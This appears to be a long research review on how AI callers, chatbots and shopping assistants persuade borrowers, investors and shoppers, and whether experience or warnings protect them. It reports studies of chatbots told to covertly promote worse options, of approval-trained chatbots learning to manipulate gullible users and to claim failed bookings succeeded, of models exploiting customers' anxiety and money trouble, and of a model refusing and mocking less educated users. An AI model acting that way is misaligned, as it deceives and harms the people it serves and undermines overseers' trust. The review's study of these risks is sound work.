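Human callers closed most of the gap within days, but never all of it. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments, which suggests that four days of AI calls made them slightly less cooperative with the lender for a year.

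Inexperienced human callers did not do the same lasting damage. Staff in about their first month collected 1.5 points less than senior colleagues on the first day, but the difference mostly disappeared as other callers took over. But these beginners were still far more effective than the AI, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

Choi and colleagues also compared debts just above and just below 300 yuan. The lender left nearly all the smaller debts to AI permanently, whereas human callers took over the larger ones by the sixth day. In this comparison, the gap grew to 9.2 points after 30 days and was still 4.6 points after a year. Human callers made fewer calls as debts aged, but the AI kept calling people with small debts almost twice a day all year. Each AI call was less persuasive, but calls cost the lender so little that it had no need to stop.

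### Promises to a machine

Part of the gap came from human callers phoning more often and, in some periods, calling more of the borrowers' relatives and colleagues. But from April 2022 neither humans nor AI called relatives or colleagues in the first few days, and the AI still collected 9.4 points less by the fourth day.

Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. In the first call they answered, 65% of borrowers who spoke to a human promised to pay, compared with 44% of those who spoke to the AI. Of the borrowers who promised, 54% of those who spoke to a human paid the same day, compared with 34% of those who spoke to the AI. Among borrowers who made no promise, the difference was much smaller, 28% against 22%.

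Borrowers chose whether to promise, so these figures don't prove that promising caused anyone to pay. But the explanation is more convincing because the human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, which should have made promises to them look weaker on a same-day measure.

The experiment can't show how AI affects people who have never been late before, because the lender always assigned first-time late payers to human callers. Credit scores are the nearest substitute, but a poor one, because a low score can belong to a newcomer or to someone with a long record of missed payments. When AI handled a debt permanently, it fell furthest behind human callers among low-score borrowers. In the randomized experiment, where humans soon took over, the lasting loss was smallest for low-score borrowers and largest for high-score ones. Choi and colleagues think high-score borrowers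 mostly need a reminder while others need persuading, which fits the first result better than the second.

Being hard to persuade doesn't necessarily help borrowers either. Paying a few days late cost little, because late charges averaged only 0.7% of the overdue amount. But after 90 days the lender reported the default and refused to lend to the person again, so a less persuasive caller might do more harm to someone who could have paid.

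### When customers don't know it's a machine

Two other studies suggest that the AI underperformed in large part because its voice was recognisable. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Its chatbots predate today's language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When customers were told before the conversation that they were talking to a chatbot, purchases fell by 79.7%. By those figures, a disclosed chatbot would have sold about 19% less than an inexperienced human.

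Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less among people who had used AI before, so people new to AI were harder to sell to here. It is doubtful that this protected them, because Choi and colleagues describe the product as an attractive offer to renew a loan. The offer being a renewal also implies that the experiment included no first-time borrowers.

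*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, by Fang, Chang and colleagues, found that AI callers not identified as AI could collect debts better than people. In two randomized experiments with a loan collection firm, the AI outperformed human staff by 49% to 94% when its tone suited the case, which meant being friendly with people who were only slightly behind and stern with people who had been late repeatedly. With the wrong tone, the AI did worse than human staff because it followed its instructions more closely than they did.

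The AI's advantage over human collectors was larger when the suitable tone was stern, so it was largest with repeat late payers, who presumably had the most practice at dealing with collectors.

### A choice with a right answer

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an online experiment in which one investment option was plainly worse, which makes advice easier to judge. Participants first decided how many of 100 tokens to put into an index fund in each of six rounds. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 tokens per round and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 tokens per round and 3%.

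For someone who invests *x* tokens a round, the payout is the growth of the index multiplied by

- (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with Provider A
- (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with Provider B

At 50 tokens, these come to 43.68 and 42.68, so A is better however the index performs. At 100 tokens, they come to 89.18 and 91.18, so B is better. B overtakes A at about 67 tokens. Each participant therefore had one option that dominated the other, but had to do some arithmetic to tell which.

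The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It had all the information it needed, and it picked the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, they told it to promote one provider, chosen at random, and never to admit doing so. They gave it no particular arguments or persuasion techniques to use.

Some participants talked to a chatbot with no stated owner. Others knew that their chatbot came from a bank and that the bank's earnings depended on their choice, but they didn't know which choice paid the bank. A third group talked to another participant who earned a commission for selling one of the providers, and a smaller group talked to a financial adviser.

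| Adviser | Right choices when promoting the better provider | Right choices when promoting the worse provider | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. Knowing that the bank had a financial interest did not make people more resistant.

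Both chatbots clearly swayed investors more than the ordinary participants did. Their advantage over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. The chatbots and the human advisers mostly based their arguments on the fees, and most investors sent only one message. GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness, giving the chatbots an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. These ratings statistically account for much of the AI's advantage, but they don't show what made its advice more convincing.

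Investors had little reason to resist, because choosing the wrong provider cost them less than nine pence on average, given the odds in the game. The adviser or bank earned £2.50 from a successful recommendation. People choosing a real pension fund might check the fees more carefully, but they would also lose much more if they didn't, because fees compound over decades.

People who got bad advice were also fairly satisfied with it, and investors who are that satisfied with a mistake are unlikely to learn from it. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse provider and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

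### Did knowledge protect investors?

Greubel and colleagues split investors by how much they had put into the fund. They reasoned that people who invested 67 tokens or more understood the task better, because the index was likely to grow. These investors also scored slightly higher on a four-question test of financial knowledge. The next table gives the share who chose the right provider.

| Adviser | Large investors, better provider promoted | Large investors, worse provider promoted | Small investors, better provider promoted | Small investors, worse provider promoted |
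|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 95.0% | 48.4% | 74.4% | 15.8% |
| Bank's chatbot | 93.3% | 47.9% | 85.6% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary participant | 91.7% | 70.5% | 66.4% | 23.3% |

Without advice, 87.7% of large investors and 28.1% of small investors chose correctly. Bad advice from the neutral chatbot lowered these shares by 39 percentage points among large investors and 12 among small ones. It seems to have hurt the better-informed large investors more, but most small investors would have chosen wrongly anyway, so few of them could switch from a right choice to a wrong one. Good advice raised the share of correct choices by 46 points among small investors and seven among large ones.

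Small investors were easier to sway than large ones, whether the advice came from a neutral chatbot, the bank's chatbot or a human adviser. We can measure this by subtracting the share of right choices under bad advice from the share under good advice. With the neutral chatbot, the difference is 47 percentage points for large investors and 59 for small ones. With the bank's chatbot, it is 45 and 67, and with a human adviser, 21 and 43. Greubel and colleagues report no statistical test of this comparison, but gaps this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

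AI swayed both small and large investors more than people did, but it did not widen the gap between them, which was 12 points with one chatbot, 21 with the other, and 22 with a human. If that holds elsewhere, replacing human advisers with AI would increase the harm from bad advice, but no more for less knowledgeable people than for others.

However, the amount invested is only a rough measure of how well people understand the fees. Many people may prefer the fund with the lower management fee. That preference would lead large investors to the right provider and small investors to the wrong one, even if both groups understood the fees equally well. Large investors may then have been harder to sway because they started with a stronger preference for Provider B.

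More direct measures suggest that knowledge helps a little and experience makes almost no difference. Among people whose adviser promoted the worse provider, each extra correct answer on the knowledge test was associated with about five more correct choices per 100 people. People's own ratings of their financial experience made no measurable difference. More knowledgeable people may have chosen better because they were better at the arithmetic, not because they resisted persuasion.

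Few participants in this experiment were true novices. Participants averaged 3.5 correct answers out of four, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about the instructions twice. About half of those who talked to a chatbot used generative AI daily or almost daily. Only about 1% (around 13 of 1,200) had never used it, which is too few to show how AI affects people new to it.

### Task, technology or people?

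AI may have done better with investors because the task was easier. The investors had to pick a provider anyway, so following the chatbot's advice required no sacrifice, whereas late borrowers had to pay money they might not have had. Promises made to a machine are also weaker, but that matters only when the AI's task depends on getting a promise. The task can't explain everything, though, since AI callers whose identity was hidden collected more than people did in the study by Fang, Chang and colleagues.

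The technology also differed. The Chinese lender's AI chose from scripted replies, while GPT-5 mini could write an answer to whatever the investor asked. Upgrades to the lender's software raised collections over the first five days by up to three percentage points, about a quarter of the average gap. But the upgrades mainly improved how well the AI understood speech, so they are a poor guide to what a modern language model could do. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tests language models on debt negotiations with varied borrowers and reports that most models succeed less than 75% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they would do better or worse than human collectors.

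Finally, the two groups of people differed. The lender's late borrowers were 27 years old on average and were answering a call they probably didn't want. The investors were paid volunteers, and many used AI every day. They knew they were talking to a chatbot and followed its advice more often than a person's, the reverse of what happened in the 2019 sales calls. Greater familiarity with AI may be one reason for the reversal.

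These differences occurred together, so the studies can't fully separate them. But the experiments with hidden callers suggest that the lender's AI did badly largely because it sounded like a machine and kept to a script, so its poor results are weak evidence that today's AI callers would fail to persuade. Greubel and colleagues note that since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has generally required firms to tell people by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI.

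A firm could still have a human adviser deliver the AI's recommendations. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that involving a human adviser helped largely by making the AI's advice more emotionally appealing. A customer who distrusts machines might accept a bad recommendation from a friendly adviser who is only passing it on.

Inexperience with AI and inexperience with money may therefore have opposite effects. People new to AI were less willing to buy when they knew the seller was a machine, while investors who seemed to know less about finance were easier to sway. If both patterns hold today, a trader who has dealt with moneylenders but is new to chatbots is less at risk from an AI lender than her nephew, who uses chatbots but knows little about credit. No experiment has yet compared these two kinds of borrower.

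## Do AI assistants sway experienced users too, and does knowing AI help?

No study has compared people like the trader with people like her nephew, but separate experiments have tested AI persuasion on people who know a product well and on people who use AI often. Shopping assistants steered regular e-book readers towards the titles researchers chose to promote, and using AI often has not measurably protected people. Short lessons and warnings about how AI persuades have worked better, though the strongest evidence for them comes from politics.

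### Regular readers and sponsored books

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the best test on people who know the product. All the participants lived in the United States, and two-thirds finished at least two books a month. They chose from a catalogue of almost 5,500 well-rated titles that cost $7.40 on average. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no better or worse than the rest. Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

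Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The last two columns show how many people kept their book instead of taking a dollar, before and after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book | Kept it after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
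| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Same, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share increased greatly when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Salvi and colleagues tested five AI models from different companies, and the share ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

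Few people noticed the persuasion. Compared with search, the persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 39 people in 100 but led only about 11 more in 100 to notice any bias. About 12% of search users also reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored, so some reports were probably guesses. Telling the chatbot to be subtle reduced the seller's influence considerably, but it also lowered reports of bias almost to the rate among search users.

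### What the books were worth to their readers

The researchers offered people a dollar to test whether they valued the books they had chosen. They lowered the offer from $2 because almost everyone in a pilot took the money. People who had used the persuasive chatbot were no more likely than search users to take the dollar. After the reveal, about 5% of persuasive chatbot users changed their minds and took the money, but the group still kept their books about as often as search users did.

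This is good evidence against a large loss, but it can't exclude a moderate one. The margin of error allows for a drop of up to 4.7 percentage points in the share of people who kept their book. If the whole drop came from the 39% whose choice had changed, they would have been about 12 points less likely to keep their books. The test also measures only whether a book was worth more than a dollar to its reader. Someone persuaded to pick a book worth $2 to her instead of one worth $5 would keep either one.

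Most participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so they may not have cared much which book they got. People choosing a loan or a pension have more reason to resist persuasion.

### Underselling the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots persuaded people. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book extravagantly and often told readers that a sponsored title suited their tastes. They described the other books in flat, minimal language or added caveats, such as a warning that the pacing was slow. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

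How the chatbots treated the unsponsored books best predicted what people chose. In the statistical model, readers were 21 percentage points more likely to pick a sponsored book if the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored ones than if it treated all the books alike. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions of the unsponsored books and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Extravagant praise had no clear association with choices, perhaps because it varied so little. The chatbots chose their tactics in response to each conversation, so these are correlations and may partly reflect which readers were easy to persuade.

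Underselling could explain why so many regular readers followed the chatbot. People who buy a lot of books have probably learned to discount words like "masterpiece", but a dull sentence about a rival title gives them no reason for suspicion. The chatbot also doesn't have to lie, and demonstrably false praise was rare. A lending chatbot could likewise describe its own loan in detail and mention in passing that some borrowers find the cheaper app slow.

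### Other experiments with assistants

In the e-book experiment, sponsored books were as good as the others. In three smaller experiments, the assistants pushed people towards something worse or more expensive, or people often noticed they were being pushed.

Zac and Gal describe one of them in *ProMarket*, an online publication of the University of Chicago. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who used search, and those who used the steering version spent over €1 more. The clothes chatbot users bought had no better customer ratings.

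This is the clearest sign of a financial loss in a shopping experiment, because shoppers covered every extra euro from their own payment. But customer ratings are a crude measure of quality, and a longer-lasting T-shirt might not be rated higher. Zac and Gal attribute part of the increase to the chatbots' preference for established brands over best-sellers, which would raise spending even if nobody had told the chatbot to sell. The chatbot users trusted their tool less than the search users trusted theirs and found the task harder, yet they spent more, so being wary of AI in general evidently did not stop them from following its suggestions.

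*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 participants considered hypothetical problems, each with one good option and three bad ones, some of them clearly harmful. In the financial problems, people who talked to an agent with a hidden motive switched to a bad option in about 60% of cases. People who talked to a neutral agent did so in 35.8% of cases according to the abstract, but 28.3% according to the results section. Giving the agent a list of established manipulation techniques as well as the hidden motive made it no more effective overall.

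Most participants considered the manipulative agents helpful. Sabour and colleagues looked for traits that predicted bad financial choices and found that people with lower self-esteem were more susceptible, with weaker evidence that people who trusted AI more were too. The choices had no real consequences. The researchers also excluded people whose health might make the experiment distressing, so the results may not apply to some of the people at greatest risk.

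An early experiment suggests that people can notice an AI assistant trying to influence them and still be swayed. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant built on GPT-4, now a very old model, that promoted one of two products. About 36% of participants would have made the opposite hypothetical purchase if the assistant had promoted the other product. Most participants (61%) noticed that it was trying to influence them, and the effect was smaller among them but still significant.

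This complicates the argument that persuasion knowledge protects users. Someone may recognise a sales pitch and still find it convincing, or may not care enough to look for a better option. They can also know which product an assistant is promoting but not what it has left out about the others.

### Labels and warnings

Labels, the usual way to tell customers about advertising, did little in the e-book experiment. The warning and the "Sponsored" labels together reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but given the margin of error, the true change could be anything from a 15-point decrease to a 4-point increase. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so this comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single randomized group.

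Even when sponsored books were labelled, only 40% of participants said they had noticed bias. Some may have thought that an openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw which books were sponsored but did not use that information to judge the chatbot's arguments. That would be a particular problem when the chatbot undersells the other books, because the label is on the promoted book but much of the persuasion is in the descriptions of the others.

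A differently worded warning worked much better in politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with an AI model that argued against their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that a model can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. Their opinions moved about half as far as those of people who had not read the warning (a 48% reduction, 95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

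If labels had worked as well on book buyers, they would have cut the share choosing a sponsored book by about 17 points, which is slightly outside the margin of error. The political warning may have worked better because it described the tactic, selective presentation, and so prepared people for what the model would leave out. In the second political experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. A "Sponsored" label gives people similar information about what the chatbot is promoting.

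The tasks also differed. People in the political experiments started with an opinion to defend, while someone browsing for a book may be happy to let the chatbot decide. Nobody has tested the political warning on shoppers, so it is unclear whether better wording would be enough.

The political warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. That is encouraging, because a warning that put people off all AI advice could harm newcomers more than it helped them. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, so it was fresh in their minds, and Campbell and Kirmani's work on suspicion suggests that this matters. The experiments don't show whether people would still resist persuasion months after reading it.

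### Using AI and understanding it

Frequent users of AI have had more chances to notice its mistakes, but they may also have become used to relying on it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* recorded both use and expertise, and tested whether a lesson about AI protected people.

Half of the 274 participants, chosen at random, took a 15-minute interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers and chose between responses to earn a reward. The tutorial also showed how models use emotional appeals and tailor their messages to the listener. The other half watched a video about the history of AI.

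All of them then talked to an AI agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Depending on the group, the agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving any good cause, or recommended hotels, some of which it had been set up to favour. Participants knew they would not pay anything.

The tutorial reduced the odds of giving in by 42%, though the result is barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). In the group that had watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the agent that had no good cause. If the average effect applied to this group, the tutorial would have lowered that share to about 22%.

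Prior experience with AI made almost no difference. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means people who scored higher were less likely to give in. Except for the tutorial, each ratio is for one step up the researchers' scale.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Took the tutorial | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.96 |
| Experience with AI | 0.98 | 0.77 to 1.25 |
| Expertise in AI | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.20 |
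| Experience with persuasion | 1.26 | 1.08 to 1.47 |

These estimates don't rule out a real effect of AI experience, because small differences per step add up. If two people are three steps apart on the scale, the more experienced one's odds of giving in could plausibly be anywhere from half to twice the other person's. The experiment gives no sign that using AI protects people, but it is too small to show that it doesn't.

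People who reported more experience with persuasion gave in more often. This may be because people who are easily persuaded have more of that experience to report, rather than because the experience weakened them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a long history of dealing with salespeople protects someone.

People's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire did not predict whether they gave in, even though the tutorial raised those scores. The questionnaire asked people to rate their own abilities, so it may have measured confidence more than understanding. The tutorial may also have worked by making people more alert for the next half-hour. Either way, a company or regulator couldn't use a questionnaire like this to identify who an AI system would sway most easily.

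The tutorial seems to have made people resist good causes as well as bad ones. Agreement fell in all three situations, including the request for a charitable donation. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no cause, which might mean they had become more discerning. But that comparison includes only the people who agreed, and there were few of them in each group. A lesson that made newcomers refuse everything would also hurt those who would benefit from a loan or a better product.

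### How much do laboratory experiments exaggerate?

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation that gave the AI every opportunity to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

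For the next eight weeks, the assistant in one group followed an instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the same assistant without that instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

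The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those shifts would correspond to swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

This tenfold gap reflects low exposure and low susceptibility per contact, both components of expected loss. Only about half of the people in the covert group saw an argument for the side the assistant was promoting, which accounts for a factor of two. The argument also had less effect on those who saw it, which accounts for the remaining factor of about five. The assistant spent 54 words on basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

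Velez and colleagues tried to increase exposure to the argument by choosing a policy that relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money. When too few people had seen the argument after five weeks, they added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw the assistant mention basic income.

Shopping assistants wouldn't have this difficulty, because someone who asks for a book or a loan has already raised the subject, and an assistant that recommends products has to describe them. In a preliminary test closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which for some of them had secret instructions to defend social media's effects on mental health. Compared with a balanced assistant, the assistant with secret instructions moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was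 still 0.10 three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work, at least moderately, once the conversation is on the right subject.

Users of the covert assistant in the main trial were also slightly more likely to think it was biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But readers in the e-book experiment rated the persuasive chatbot more highly than the search page (4.2 out of 5 against 3.8). People may dislike unexpected political opinions from an assistant more than they dislike enthusiasm about a novel they asked for, so a shop might be able to steer its customers for longer before they leave.

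Evidence from ordinary shopping is still limited. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) used browsing records and AI conversations that people had agreed to share, and reports that assistants can move users towards brands they had not previously engaged with. But the researchers did not randomize which brands an assistant mentioned, so someone who asked about running shoes and later visited a shoe brand's website may have been about to do so anyway.

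Laboratory conditions may also exaggerate effects on shoppers in other ways. The e-book readers had a single session and little at stake, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. That request is especially important here because one of the main things experienced buyers have learned is where to check.

### How far each kind of experience protects

People experienced with a product were still very open to AI persuasion, but the e-book experiment also limits how much more susceptible novices could have been. If 22% of novices would have chosen a sponsored book with ordinary search, and the chatbot had persuaded every novice to choose one, its effect on them would have been 78 percentage points, twice the 39 points measured among regular readers. So in this task, being a regular reader could at most have halved a person's susceptibility, and it may not have reduced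 it at all.

The same data could be used to study experience with AI, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI assistants. They published comparisons between AI models but not between kinds of user. About 37% of participants used AI every day, and comparing them with everyone else would reliably detect a difference in the chatbot's effect only if it was at least about 19 points. People who had never used AI made up 4.5% of the sample, or about 18 people for each version of the shop, which is far too few to study separately.

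In the eight-week political trial, the covert assistant's effect was somewhat larger among people who had used the platform most beforehand, although most differences between groups were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. This doesn't support the idea that using an assistant teaches people to notice when it is trying to persuade them. Users' trust in the assistant rose slightly over the first four weeks, before any persuasion began.

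None of these experiments compared people with more and less experience of buying online. The closest evidence still comes from the retail field experiments, in which shoppers who had recently spent little responded more to some uses of AI.

Teaching people how AI persuades has the best evidence behind it, because researchers chose at random who got the lesson. The effects were moderate, and the experiments measured them within minutes of the lesson. A clear warning at the start of a conversation about a loan would probably protect the trader who is new to chatbots more than a year of asking a chatbot for recipes would.

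Joseph's experience might protect him better than the e-book readers' experience protected them, because he already knows of a cheaper app and can check its price without the chatbot. An assistant that plays down the alternatives has the most influence over people who have no other way to learn about them. Joseph would lose much of his advantage if he started asking the same assistant to compare lenders.

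## Could assistants and agents single out inexperienced users or serve them worse?

The assistants in those experiments followed the same instructions with everyone, so any gap between novices and experienced users had to come mainly from the users. But an assistant could also treat Amina and Joseph differently. In simulations, training on user approval taught a chatbot to manipulate only the people who rewarded it. Some models answer less accurately when a user seems less educated, which can hurt people without persuading them of anything. And if people let an AI agent buy for them, sellers will have to persuade the agent instead of the customer.

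### Training on approval

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are attractive training data because developers can collect them for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on such ratings to see what it would learn. A second language model simulated the users, since an experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

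In each round of training, the chatbot, a small Meta model (Llama 3 8B), replied to simulated users, and the second model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, and used the adjusted version in the next round.

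In one set of conversations, simulated users described a bad habit such as gambling, overspending or smoking. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them, despite its earlier safety training. One user, a pharmacist, wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

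Real users are more varied, so the researchers also tested a mix in which only 2% of users were gullible. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described the gullible ones as easily convinced and the rest as independent. It learned to encourage bad habits in the gullible users while giving everyone else sound advice.

To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 users are gullible. Independent users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while gullible users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9.

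| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gullible users | 8.02 |

Treating the two groups differently earns the highest rating, so training pushes the chatbot towards it. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see it rise by about 1% and might consider the new version slightly better.

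Gullible people are not necessarily inexperienced, but the chatbot doesn't have to recognise either trait to single users out. In follow-up tests, Williams and colleagues made half the users gullible and gave the chatbot other clues to tell them apart. In one test, the profiles differed only in that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to rely on colour faster than it learned to rely on profiles that described people as gullible. In another test, all users began with the same message, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

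A lending chatbot could learn in the same way from a user's mention of a first loan. If first-time borrowers liked confident promises more than regular borrowers did, training on approval would encourage the chatbot to make them such promises. But if it was regular borrowers like Joseph who rewarded flattery, the chatbot would learn to flatter them. Training on approval teaches a chatbot to manipulate the users who reward manipulation, who may or may not be novices.

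### Attempts to fix it

Williams and colleagues found that mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings and backfired in others. For example, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but began talking people out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar risk in training models to be truthful, which can reward subtler deception.

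Approval data have also caused problems in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI released the update partly because people who tried it beforehand had liked it.

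*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how another team improved a commercial chatbot without training directly on users' approval. It notes that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The developers used predicted approval only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies, which should weaken the incentive to manipulate but doesn't remove it.

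There is good evidence that training on user approval data can make a real chatbot too agreeable. The evidence that such training leads a chatbot to target particular people comes from simulations with one small model, now more than two years old.

### Following a seller's instructions

A company can also tell its assistant what to sell. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models given such an instruction would take advantage of what customers revealed about themselves. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and recorded which option each model recommended without a sales goal. They then instructed the model to promote the other option.

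In one case, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it suggested the voucher *because* money was tight.

To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues varied one sentence in the customer's message. For example, some customers wrote that they didn't really understand how these things worked, while others wrote that they knew in some detail. The researchers counted how often the assistant used that sentence as a reason to accept the promoted option, decide immediately or stop asking others. The table shows how much the sales goal raised this rate for vulnerable customers, minus how much it raised the rate for customers who said the opposite, in percentage points.

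| What the customer disclosed | Nine open-source models | Six closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling too anxious to think straight | +6.7 | +8.7 |
| Being very short of money | +10.4 | +9.0 |
| Not understanding the subject | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| Having nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The models took advantage of customers' anxiety and money trouble, but they exploited ignorance less often than knowledge. One possible reason is that a seller can also use a customer's knowledge, for example by telling someone who knows cars that she doesn't need an inspection. This result is the most direct evidence on whether assistants single out novices, and it suggests that they don't do so merely because a company gives them something to sell.

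Novices could still lose more, because the measure leaves out ordinary sales talk. With the sales goal, the open-source models pushed the company's option in 54% of replies, up from 14%. A novice who hears the same one-sided pitch as an expert has less knowledge to resist it with. Jiang and colleagues tested what the models wrote, not whether customers followed it.

Three Google Gemini models promoted the company's option in 87% to 91% of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most about 2%. How well customers are protected may therefore depend on which model a company uses, and customers usually can't tell which one that is.

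### Worse answers

A model can give some users worse answers even when nobody has asked it to sell anything. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. Because the questions stayed the same, any difference in accuracy came from the biography.

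All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for less educated users and for non-native English speakers. The drop was largest for users who were both. On the science questions, only Claude 3 Opus was clearly less accurate for less educated users in general, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop.

Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. In other refusals, it told the user that the question seemed too technical for someone of their background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

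These biographies were unusual, and many were caricatures written by a language model. People seldom describe their schooling before asking a science question, although an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but all three models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Refusals may have been mostly a problem with Claude, since GPT-4 refused almost nobody. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) likewise found that GPT-4 and a Llama model refused none of the identity groups it tested and gave them all answers of similar length.

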